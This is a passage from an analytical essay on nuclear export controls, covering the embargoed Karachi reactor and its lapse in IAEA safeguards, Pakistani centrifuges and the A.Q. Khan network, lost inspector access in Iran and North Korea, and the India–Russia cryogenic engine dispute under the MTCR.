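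The energy figure is the better measure of denial's effect. If the plant had maintained its 1973–76 average output from 1977 to 1989, it would have generated roughly 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours on top of the 7.9 billion it produced in its first 23 years. The loss was large for the plant but small for Pakistan, because the reactor was only ever a small part of the country's generating capacity.

### Home-made fuel and the lapse in inspection

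Pakistan finished its own fuel plant in 1977 and began loading Pakistani fuel in 1980. According to Shabbir, fuel shortages caused no outages after that year. By August 1990 the core contained only Pakistani fuel.

Once Pakistan succeeded in making its own fuel, inspectors could no longer rely on their method of counting bundles. The reactor burns natural uranium in short bundles of 19 rods, and a machine replaces them while the reactor is running, so there is no regular shutdown at which inspectors can look over an open core. When every bundle came from Canada, the IAEA could find out how many had arrived and check whether any were missing from the core and the storage pool. It did not know how many bundles Pakistan had made, because its safeguards at Karachi begin only when fuel reaches the reactor. Operators could in principle have loaded an undeclared bundle, left it in long enough to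 form plutonium and taken it out again, and the count of declared bundles would still have been correct.

In a secret paper of November 1981, the US State Department (1981) said that the spent fuel stored at Karachi contained most of Pakistan's plutonium. Pakistan was also building centrifuges to enrich uranium, which gave it a route to a bomb besides plutonium.

Mian, drawing on the trade newsletter Nucleonics Week, writes that the IAEA's director general told its board of governors in late 1981 that the agency could no longer certify that nobody had diverted spent fuel. Ruby (1981), in the Baltimore Sun article *Diversion of Nuclear Fuel for Arms May Go Undetected U.S. Admits*, reported a slightly softer warning, that the agency "soon may be unable" to account for all of Pakistan's material. The US ambassador to the agency told senators that it could detect a diversion in Pakistan only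 with new cameras and more frequent visits.

*The Annual Report for 1982* (IAEA, 1983) states that the agency found no sign of diversion anywhere but could not draw a conclusion in two cases, which the report does not name. *Progress in safeguards*, an article by Tempus, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, identifies them only as power plants, but the dates and Mian's account leave little doubt that Karachi was one. According to another IAEA publication of the period, the director general had reported such a failure to the board only twice in some twenty years of safeguards, and both cases fell under facility-specific agreements. The agency could not rule out diversion in these cases, but it did not accuse Pakistan of diverting anything.

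The IAEA asked Pakistan to let it move its video cameras and install electronic bundle counters. The counters record each bundle as it leaves the reactor, whoever made it, so inspectors no longer need to know how many went in. Pakistan accepted some of the changes in January 1982. After more negotiation, the rest were in place in early 1983, and the IAEA could again certify that there was no diversion at the plant.

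The lapse lasted a little over a year. The damage was limited because Pakistan did not renounce the 1969 safeguards agreement when Canada broke off its support, so inspectors still had a right to be there, and because the fix was cheap and technical. But the IAEA needed Pakistan's consent to the new equipment, and Canada no longer supplied anything it could threaten to withhold.

The industry that made the reactor's fuel stayed closed to inspectors. The cancelled Canadian deal shows that Pakistan wanted a fuel plant before the cut-off, so denial did not create that ambition, but it did change who built the plant and on what terms. Canada's 1974 policy attached peaceful-use conditions to its equipment, so a plant bought from Canada would probably have been open to inspectors.

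Later refusals led Pakistan to make more of its own reactor materials. Shabbir writes that restrictions on tubing made of Zircaloy, the zirconium alloy that encloses the fuel, endangered Karachi's supply. Pakistan responded with a zirconium plant in 1993, a tube mill, and a plant to make the magnesium needed to produce zirconium. The link between refusal and domestic capability is much clearer here than for the fuel plant, because a country with one small reactor had little other reason to make its own zirconium. Some of this capability could also serve the plutonium production reactor that Pakistan was building at Khushab, which reportedly runs on natural uranium and heavy water, as Karachi does.

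### Running the plant without its designer

Hussain's paper describes in unusual detail how the embargo affected the plant. The operator had no spare seals or drawings for the six valves that shut the reactor down in an emergency. It had opened one for inspection only once, although daily tests wore them hard. The control computers dated from the mid-1960s, and Pakistani engineers spent 15 person-years rewriting the software to keep them running. In 1988 an inspection revealed growing cracks in the jaws that the refuelling machine uses to grip the reactor. Pakistan's regulator kept the plant shut until the staff had made and tested new jaws.

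For lack of specialists, a fault in one fuel channel, G12, went undiagnosed for ten years. In 1983 the refuelling machine would not lock onto the channel because one end had drawn back. The operator altered the machine so that it would, and carried on. An IAEA team examined the problem in 1989 and recommended removing the channel. *Assessment of the Integrity of KANUPP Fuel Channels* (Cheadle, Celovsky and colleagues, 1996) describes what Canadian and Pakistani engineers found when they did so in November 1993. A leaking joint had let heavy water into the gap around the pressure tube, the pipe that holds the fuel. The water had completely corroded away a bearing, and the springs that keep the hot tube from touching the cooler one around it had broken into small rings.

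Other hazards predate the embargo. Heavy water picks up tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and leaks expose the people who clean them up. Mian cites a 1979 Pakistani paper reporting that 64 workers took in at least twice the permitted amount of tritium during the reactor's first five years, for most of which Canada was still helping. The leaks continued, and in 1989 the plant lost 40 tonnes of heavy water, more than a quarter of its stock, in a single spill. The spill also worried the IAEA's inspectors because tritium can boost the yield of a nuclear weapon, and the agency added safeguards on the heavy water in 1990.

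Pakistan was never entirely cut off. The IAEA sent teams to review the plant's operation in 1985 and 1989, and according to Hussain, both teams found that it met the agency's operating standards. But Pakistan lacked contact with the people who ran similar reactors.

### Help limited to safety

That contact resumed in mid-1989, when the CANDU Owners Group admitted Pakistan and India to its information exchange programme. Canadian utilities and Atomic Energy of Canada had founded the group in 1984. Martin notes that Canada allowed the two countries' admission without public consultation or parliamentary debate. Pakistan also joined the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989.

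For India, the exchange led to talks about particular reactors. In June 1994 a former president of Atomic Energy of Canada's reactor business warned the IAEA that a pressure tube in one of the two Canadian-supplied reactors in Rajasthan could rupture at any time. Nine Canadian and nine Indian specialists met the next month to discuss the tubes. Martin doubts that safety was the only motive, since India was looking for foreign companies to replace such tubes and Atomic Energy of Canada would have liked the work.

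Pakistan received engineering help as well as information. In May 1990 Canada changed its policy to let its engineers work on the Karachi reactor, but only through the IAEA and only on remedies the agency had recommended. The Safe Operation of KANUPP project followed in 1991. An IAEA steering committee reviewed the tasks, and the owners' group managed the Canadian contractors. Pakistan's government approved $32 million for the work, about half of what the plant had cost to build.

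Besides removing G12, the engineers inspected seven other channels, the main steam and cooling pipes, and two of the six steam generators, and found them in good condition. The operator stopped using the reactor's booster rods, extra fuel that helps to restart a reactor after a shutdown, because of doubts about their cooling. Canadian plants had also stopped using them. By 1995 the operator was adding a third emergency diesel generator and planning a separate emergency water supply for the steam generators. IAEA experts who walked through the plant in 1993 judged that, with minor changes, it could withstand an earthquake twice as strong as the one it was designed for.

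Cheadle and colleagues judged that the pressure tubes were probably fit for at least five more years from 1993, but they had looked at only 8 of the 208 channels and could not confirm that the springs were in place in the others. They calculated that if a tube cracked, the operators would have about 15 hours to notice the leak and shut down the reactor. Hussain lists the gas system that would detect such a leak as still needing review.

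Canada's restriction of its help to safety work was hard to apply. Canada allowed inspections and expert advice, but did not accept that replacing worn parts of the refuelling machine was a safety matter. Hussain points out that this machine holds back the reactor's high-pressure coolant during fuel changes, so a failure could cause a leak. Safety work could also increase output. Pakistan's regulator had limited the reactor to about 60 per cent of its power from 1989 because of the channel problem, and in the year after the engineers removed G12, the plant had its best output since the embargo. A Canadian foreign ministry official conceded that safety and efficiency at a reactor cannot be clearly separated.

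The critics' main complaint is that Canada helped keep an ageing reactor running beside a huge city. Karachi had 3.5 million people in 1972 and about 10 million in 1998, and Mian puts the reactor 20 km from its centre. In November 1992 the president of Canada's own nuclear regulator advised the government that, on the limited information available, continued operation was "imprudent". The project went ahead, and the operator expected it to add ten years to the plant's 30-year design life. Mian argues that Pakistan hardly needed the electricity. It had more generating capacity than it could use, and cutting losses on its power lines by about three percentage points would have made up for the reactor's output. He also suspects other motives for keeping the plant open. An official had called it a window for acquiring Western nuclear technology, and Mian thinks some of what Pakistan acquired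 this way could have ended up at Khushab, though he offers no evidence that any did.

The complaint is partly right. Pakistan's government approved the money because Canada had promised aid, and the case for running the reactor for ten more years would have been weaker without it. But Pakistan had already run the reactor for more than a decade without Canada, with failing parts and an undiagnosed fault in its core. If Canada had refused again, Pakistan would probably have kept the reactor running anyway, as India did with its reactors at Tarapur without American help. Canada might have done better to offer its help in exchange for a closing date.

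### Why the reactor performed badly

Hussain blames the high number of outages mainly on the loss of the supplier's support. Mian accepts that the embargo caused the dip after 1976, but thinks the overall record suggests poor management by the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which owns the plant.

The embargo is the only explanation that fits the timing of the collapse, because the grid, the design and the managers were much the same in 1979 as in 1974. The lack of fuel explains only part of the damage, because spare parts and advice were harder to replace than uranium. After Pakistani fuel arrived, the reactor still averaged 20 per cent through the 1980s. It stopped for six months in 1982 for repairs to valves and other critical equipment, and for four months in 1985, mainly for work on the turbine and generator.

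Karachi's grid helps explain why the plant did only moderately well even with Canadian help. The grid was small and unstable, and the reactor could not adjust to the wide swings in demand between day and night, so the plant had to run below full power for its first 15 years. This also weakens Mian's case, because his energy figure is almost the same as the plant's load factor, which falls when the grid cannot take the power, however good the managers are.

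The early design was also a handicap. The plant's director said that it became obsolete almost as soon as it was built, and sea air and salt water corroded its equipment. The only Canadian-type reactor with a lower lifetime figure in Mian's table is the first Rajasthan unit, at 23.1 per cent. That was also an early Canadian export that lost its supplier, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of design and embargo. Four larger reactors that started up at Pickering in Canada between 1971 and 1973 had lifetime figures of 61 to 70 per cent.

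Management is the hardest factor to judge. In an average year, equipment faults caused 1,243 of the 1,468 hours that the plant lost to unplanned stops, and human error caused only 83. But good maintenance prevents equipment faults, and a trade journal reported in 1991 that the staff discovered many ageing problems only when something failed catastrophically. Still, by 1994 the operator had matched its best Canadian-era year with a much older plant. Poor management probably made the plant's bad record somewhat worse, but there is little sign that it caused the bad record.

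Hussain calls the embargo "a blessing in disguise" because it made the plant set up its own workshops, computer division, inspection laboratory and training centres. These were real gains, and some improved safety. But he observes that plants in developed countries do not need such departments, and concludes that a nuclear plant must have support from the country that supplied it, because no operator can match that country's research and experience. Pakistan had learned to fuel and repair a reactor, much less than India learned over the same period. It turned to a new foreign supplier, China, for its second nuclear power plant, at Chashma.

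## Uranium centrifuges built despite supplier controls

Pakistan began building its uranium centrifuges in the 1970s, using designs that one of its scientists, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had stolen in Europe. More than a dozen other countries have built centrifuges, many of them without outside help. Supplier controls did not stop them, and specialists disagree about how much the controls slowed them.

Making the nuclear material is the hardest step in building a weapon, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge plant concentrates this slightly lighter isotope by spinning uranium gas at high speed in many cylinders. The same plant can raise the concentration to about 5 per cent for a power station or about 90 per cent for a bomb.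 The wartime plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which used an older method, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, according to an article by the physicist R. Scott Kemp quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). He put the cost at perhaps $20 million in 2014. Foreign intelligence services can easily miss a building that small.

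### Kemp's study

Supplier controls are based on the assumption that most countries cannot make nuclear weapons without importing the equipment. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this stopped being true decades ago. Kemp, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once advised the US State Department, examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries. In the MIT News interview *3 Questions*, he refers to 21 programmes, as does Nextgov's news report on the study, *Expert* (2014). One country may have run two programmes, but neither account explains the difference.

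Kemp interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, worked out what a basic centrifuge requires, and used once-secret American and British government studies of the same question. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", resources that he thinks many or most developing countries could now match. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states built their plants without outside help. The two numbers may measure different things, since a state can have modest means and still get some help.

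In Kemp's account, technology was a real barrier to building centrifuges at first, but that barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has hardly changed, while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. Early American estimates are consistent with an initial barrier. Around 1960, experts at the US Atomic Energy Commission thought that non-industrial countries such as Cuba or Egypt would take about eight years to build a centrifuge plant, would need help from a more advanced state, and would struggle to keep the plant completely secret, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The commission's staff recommended secrecy and safeguards, at a time when both could still make a large difference.

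Kemp does not want to abolish controls. He accepts that they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges, limit other routes to the bomb, and slow a state down because it has to solve problems that a supplier could have solved for it. He also thinks they can make things harder for governments that run research badly, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's. But he thinks governments rely on controls too much and do too little about why states want nuclear weapons, which he attributes mostly to fear of attack and the desire for status. Most of the countries that built centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to build a bomb.

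His history is good evidence that a government with competent engineers can build a basic centrifuge by itself, but weaker evidence about the states that suppliers most want to stop. Italy and Sweden are rich industrial countries, and suppliers did not treat them as they treated Pakistan. Their success shows that the machine is fairly simple, but it doesn't show how a poor country fares when suppliers are watching its orders. Programme directors also have some reason to play down the help they got, and the sample leaves out any government that decided not to start because of the controls.

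### Why some programmes took so long

Pakistan, Iran and Libya all had a lot of trouble with centrifuges, which suggests that the technology is not so easy. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that a state that acquires a technology must still learn to make it, fit it into a larger programme and cope with its opponents' countermeasures. Because much can go wrong, he expects new technology to have little net effect on the number of nuclear-armed states. More and more countries could build nuclear weapons, but few have done so.

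Part of Pakistan's trouble was a lack of tacit knowledge. Khan stole a design that Urenco, a European enrichment company, had already abandoned. His plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine it had been working on in favour of Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete Khan's design, against an average of two years for simple centrifuges that countries developed themselves.

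That comparison would count against supplier controls if it showed that keeping foreign plans from Khan would have saved Pakistan four years, but it is not like with like. As Montgomery points out, the states that look for help are often the least able to use it, so six years may have been fast for Pakistan. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein, who followed Khan's dealings closely, think Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006), they write that Pakistan's weapons programme still depended on foreign spare parts and materials some thirty years later.

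Another explanation is bad management. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whose *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) Montgomery cites, blames long and failed weapons projects mainly on rulers who interfere with their scientists and run institutions through patronage. Montgomery also cites research finding that personal dictatorships try for nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Pakistan's plutonium and uranium teams competed in ways that harmed both, and hardly anyone supervised Khan.

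Libya is the strongest evidence for Hymans's argument. It had money and a seller willing to supply almost everything, yet after six years it still had no working plant. Export controls can hardly explain this, because Libya had found a way round them. Controls could still matter under Hymans's argument, though. Buying finished equipment may let a badly run programme hide its weaknesses for years, which it could not do if it had to make the equipment itself.

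There is some direct evidence that controls lengthened programmes. Suppliers tightened their rules after discovering Iraq's secret programme and again after Khan's exposure, and Montgomery says that this made buying parts harder. Iran first dealt with Khan in 1987 but did not test a centrifuge based on a newer design until 2009. A poor original design and Iran's own slowness in setting up manufacturing also contributed to the 22-year gap, and it is impossible to say how many of those years came from controls. Controls probably delayed weak programmes by several years, while a well-run programme could avoid much of the delay by choosing a simple machine.

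### How denied states came to supply one another

States that could not buy from the main exporters could sometimes buy from each other. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, call this second-tier proliferation. Their first tier is the countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee and the companies based there, and the second tier is every other supplier. They feared that developing countries would supply each other with what they lacked and build up their own factories until export controls had little effect. Such trade would also make weapons cheaper and quicker to get, and leave other governments less time to react.

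Pakistan was at the centre of this trade. Khan set up a network in the 1970s to buy equipment for Pakistan's centrifuge plant, relying on businessmen and experts abroad, especially in Europe. In the 1980s he and his associates began to sell as well, and by the late 1990s they could offer customers everything from centrifuges to a bomb design.

Iran became the first major customer in 1987, when it received centrifuge designs and sample machines. In the mid-1990s it bought parts from a model that Pakistan had already replaced. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man who said he represented Khan offered Iraq's intelligence service a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but war broke out three months later, and they said they never received one.

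Libya placed the biggest order. It began buying in 1997 and later asked for 10,000 centrifuges, which could have enriched enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year. The network also promised training and a workshop where Libya could make more machines. North Korea reportedly received centrifuge blueprints and components from about 1998, in a barter that also involved missiles.

Denial helped create these customers. Iran and Libya could not openly buy an enrichment plant from any major exporter, so they were willing to pay for second-hand machines of a poor design. North Korea turned to uranium for a different reason, to get round a 1994 agreement with the United States that had frozen its plutonium production. Albright and Hinderstein think Khan wanted money but also resented Western controls, which he attacked in technical journals in the late 1980s. Those articles contained information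 that Western governments kept secret, and may have served as advertising.

The network depended on the first tier more than the term "second-tier" suggests. Khan's designs came from a European company, and most of the equipment for Libya's workshop came from or through European countries, chiefly Spain and Italy. Pakistan supplied surplus machines and know-how but could not have filled Libya's order from its own factories. Much of what looked like trade among denied states was therefore also a failure of export licensing in countries that had agreed to the controls.

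American intelligence had watched Khan since the late 1970s. US efforts to stop him largely failed, partly because Washington wanted other things from Pakistan. In October 2003 the United States and Britain, working with Germany and Italy, diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December and handed over what it had, including bomb drawings in shopping bags from a Pakistani clothes shop. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004, and he confessed to supplying Libya, Iran and North Korea. The government pardoned him, kept him under house arrest and did not let outsiders question him.

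Montgomery considers the episode a success for non-proliferation. He argues that Khan's designs slowed his customers down and that, because they all bought the same parts, investigators who recognised one programme could recognise the others. Knowledge of the machines also helped in the later sabotage of Iran's plant. Albright and Hinderstein, however, believe that Khan's drawings and parts let Iran skip many difficult research steps.

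Later events favour Albright and Hinderstein, except in Libya. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has made such material. North Korea chose a better Pakistani centrifuge design than Iran's and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Khan's centrifuges did not speed up North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, because it used plutonium, but they have since added to the material for its arsenal.

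The A. Q. Khan network, the proliferation ring that Braun and Chyba feared most, had already lost its central figure when their article appeared in late 2004. Its closure had little effect on Iran and North Korea, the two customers that had learned to make centrifuges.

### What inspectors could see in Iran

Unlike India and Pakistan, Iran joined the NPT, and a safeguards agreement has covered all its nuclear material since 1974. Inspectors first saw an Iranian centrifuge in February 2003, about sixteen years after Iran's first deal with Khan, and immediately recognised the design as Dutch. Iran could lawfully have built its centrifuge plant if it had declared it, but declaring it would have warned every supplier. Supplier controls therefore gave Iran a reason to hide the plant, but Iran was also hiding possible weapons work, which those controls do not justify.

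In December 2003 Iran signed an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit sites that a state has not declared. Iran applied the protocol without ratifying it and stopped in February 2006, when the IAEA's board voted to report it to the UN Security Council. Inspectors regained wider access under a 2015 deal that limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In December 2020 the Iranian parliament ordered the government to cut back inspections unless sanctions ended, and the government did so in February 2021. Since then the IAEA has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, so it cannot say how many Iran has.

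The enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow were still under regular inspection in November 2024, when the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, visited them, according to the IAEA (2024). On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared material and activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

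The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspectors could return, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the agency's board passed another resolution critical of Iran, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again.

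The two sides in the war signed a memorandum on ending it in June 2026, and Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Few have taken place since, and in November Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the Bushehr nuclear power station, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite pictures had earlier shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium.

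Iran blames the attackers, and its ambassador to the IAEA argues that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to Iranian state television's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). Later in November, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation ruled out inspections while Iran is under threat of attack and the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). Grossi had repeated on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wants an explicit condemnation.

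Iran is right that the June 2025 attacks stopped inspections at sites inspectors had been visiting regularly, on the day the inspectors were due at a new one. But damage and danger do not fully explain the lack of access since then. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the attacks left untouched. Three are units at Bushehr, and by June 2026 inspectors had no access to the other ten, although they had visited many undamaged sites the previous autumn. Keeping inspectors out of those ten is Iran's decision. Iran did not comply with a further board resolution, also called *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which demanded access "without delay" and passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions.

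Export controls did not directly cause any of these losses, but they may have influenced which plants stayed open to inspectors. Russia built the Bushehr reactor and supplies its fuel, so Iran has a practical reason to keep it under safeguards. Iran has no such reason at the enrichment plants, which it built with smuggled technology and can run alone. Access seems to depend on whether Iran still needs something from the supplier, since inspectors also could not get into the Tehran research reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s.

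### How inspectors lost North Korea

The Soviet Union supplied North Korea's first reactor, a research reactor that started up in the 1960s. North Korea built its later reactors itself, apparently copying a 1950s British design using published technical literature. It joined the NPT in 1985 and began extracting plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in 1989. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and soon found, from samples and records, that the government had diverted several kilograms and hidden it.

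The 1994 agreement with the United States then froze work at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze and 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps six weapons. They did not see the uranium programme, for which North Korea was making purchases from Pakistan.

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium, which North Korea denied. The following month the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the monitoring equipment and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. A year later an unofficial American delegation found that the fuel rods were gone from their storage pond.

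The end of North Korea's freeze is the closest that either country comes to losing inspection because of a supplier's refusal. When Canada cut off the Karachi reactor, Pakistan kept its safeguards agreement, which did not depend on Canadian supplies. North Korea had accepted the freeze as part of a trade, and it stopped keeping its side when the oil stopped. Its purchases from Khan were already breaking the spirit of the deal, so the Americans had a reason to stop the oil. Suppliers that withhold a benefit given in exchange for inspection can therefore lose the inspection, even when the other side has cheated.

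Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new deal. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned one of its rocket launches, and none has returned since, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The IAEA now relies on satellite images and public sources. Such evidence can help find hidden sites. Montgomery writes that heat from a building probably revealed a secret enrichment plant at Kangson. In November 2026 Grossi reported that North Korea had built another extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Construction started in mid-September and the outside was complete by late October, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The images show the building's size, but inspectors would have to go inside to count the centrifuges.

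## Missiles and space rockets under the Missile Technology Control Regime

Pakistan received North Korean missile designs while Khan's laboratory was supplying North Korea with centrifuge technology. Missiles come under the MTCR, which has no treaty like the NPT or agency like the IAEA to support it.

### Why a space rocket counts as a missile

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts to its target. A satellite launcher also burns its engines for a few minutes, but it reaches a speed at which its payload stays in orbit. For short flights, a missile's maximum range is roughly the square of its speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, so a range of 300 km needs about 1.7 km per second. An intercontinental missile needs about 7 km per second and a satellite in low orbit nearly 8, so a launcher already reaches the speed of a long-range missile.

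Engineers reach such speeds by stacking several stages and dropping each one as it burns out. Missiles and launchers both need light motor casings, steerable nozzles, a guidance system, and a way of separating stages cleanly. A missile also needs a heat shield to protect its warhead as it reenters the atmosphere, and it must be ready to launch at short notice.

Hayes (1997), in *Space Power Interests*, expected space launchers to become a critical route to long-range missiles, especially in Asia, because controls were restricting more direct routes. India had already taken this route. Its first satellite launcher, the SLV-3, reached orbit in 1980, and the Agni missile, first tested in 1989, used a solid-fuel motor from the SLV-3 as its first stage. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who had led the SLV-3 project, moved to the defence laboratories and ran the missile programme.

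### The Russian engine contract

The biggest dispute between India and the MTCR was over cryogenic engines, which are much less suited to missiles. A cryogenic engine burns hydrogen and oxygen cooled until they are liquid, at about −253°C and −183°C. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, which makes it valuable for lifting heavy satellites to high orbits. But the propellants boil away, so the rocket must launch soon after fuelling. According to The Wire Science, preparing such a rocket takes days, whereas armed forces need weapons they can use almost at once.

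The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted a cryogenic upper stage for a new rocket, the GSLV, which would launch communications satellites of about two tonnes. In the late 1980s it estimated that developing the engine alone would take 15 years and that importing the technology would cut this to six, according to Frontline. Japan refused to sell, and talks with the United States failed. France asked for 10 billion rupees, which India's finance ministry considered too expensive. In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two finished stages and the technology to make more for 2.35 billion rupees, or about $128 million.

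Two months earlier, the United States had changed its export law to require sanctions on organisations that broke MTCR rules. S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, later recalled that he had warned that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure, but nobody would listen. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes his account and blames ISRO for failing to study the rules before it signed the deal.

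The same article claims in one place that the deal fell outside the MTCR, but its figures contradict this. The regime puts an engine in Category I, its most restricted class, if its total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Soviet engine had a thrust of 7.5 tonnes, or about 74,000 newtons. If it burned for 720 seconds, as the Indian version later did, its total impulse would be about 53 million newton-seconds, nearly 50 times the threshold.

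A US spokesman announced sanctions on 11 May 1992 and said that all the MTCR's members considered the deal inconsistent with the guidelines. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) lists two-year bans on licensed American exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, on imports from them, and on US government contracts with them. The United States offered to consider lifting the bans if the two ended the deal.

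The United States was right by the letter of the regime, but its military argument was weaker. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Washington objected because India had nuclear weapons technology, a dangerous dispute with Pakistan and little interest in limiting its arsenal. These were reasons to deny India missile technology in general, but no country has built a missile around a hydrogen engine. Frontline explains that the concern was partly about what India would learn from joining a hydrogen-fuelled stage to a rocket, although by 1992 India had been joining rocket stages for more than a decade.

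### Why Russia gave way

Russia inherited the contract when the Soviet Union broke up, and resisted for about a year. On 16 July 1993 its foreign ministry told India that Glavkosmos could no longer transfer the technology and production equipment, citing unforeseen circumstances.

In return, the United States offered Russia $400 million over four years for goods and services for the International Space Station, and let it launch nine commercial satellites into high orbit by 2000. Yuri Koptev, who led Russia's space team in the talks, told a parliamentary hearing that American goodwill was worth about $600 million and the Indian contract $350 million, a figure much higher than the contract price. He added that cancelling would remove a potential competitor from the launch market, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). This gives some support to the suspicion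 that denial also protects established industries, although Koptev had to defend an unpopular decision and had reason to stress the profits.

India and Russia rewrote the contract so that, for the original price, India would get four finished stages and two mock-ups for ground tests, but not the technology to make the engine. India could also buy three more stages for $3 million each, and it did. In effect, it had given up the right to make the engine in exchange for two extra stages and the mock-ups. This was a bad bargain, since a stage cost only $3 million, but Frontline reports that the government did not want to cancel the contract altogether because Russia was its main arms supplier.

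### How much technology had already crossed

A Glavkosmos spokesman said the company had transferred about 80 per cent of the engine technology and that the Indians were "ready to produce", but an American diplomatic source told The Christian Science Monitor (*Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*) that India could not complete the engines without the rest.

Some of the transfer continued after Russia had promised to stop. A paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which reported to Congress in 1998, records that ISRO staff were still working in Russian rocket factories between July and October 1993. It also cites an Indian minister's statement that Russia had sent drawings of the engine in September and that India could use them to build its own within a few years. *Rocket Engines to India*, in The Moscow Times, reports that another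 minister told parliament the new deal involved no transfer of technology, while an ISRO scientist confirmed that the drawings had arrived.

India took another 20 years to fly its own cryogenic stage successfully. The first flew in April 2010, but its engine failed at ignition, according to the Space.com article *Indian Satellite Launch Marks Big Success for New Rocket Engine* (2014). The second attempt succeeded on 5 January 2014. SpaceNews reported that the stage burned for 720 seconds and sent a 1,982 kg satellite toward high orbit. The American diplomat was closer to the truth than Glavkosmos. India's engineers had most of the documents and had worked in the factories, but they still had to learn for themselves much of what the Russians would have shown them.

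### Estimating the delay

If the import had gone as ISRO planned, India would have been making its own stages by early 1997. It first flew one successfully in January 2014, which suggests a delay of 17 years. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) puts the delay at two decades.

These figures assume the import would have run on time, but ISRO's estimates were optimistic. ISRO expected to need 15 years on its own and took more than 20, counting from Russia's withdrawal. If the import had overrun by the same proportion, it would have taken a little over eight years, until 1999, and the delay would be about 15 years.

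India's choice to rely on a foreign supplier caused part of even that delay, before any supplier let it down. ISRO started cryogenic research in 1971 but closed it down a few years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered the technology for 10 million rupees, a thousandth of what France later asked, and ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on another engine. When ISRO decided to import, it had already tested a small cryogenic engine and had a project report ready for a full-sized one. Frontline argues that India would have had the technology much earlier if it had continued the early work.

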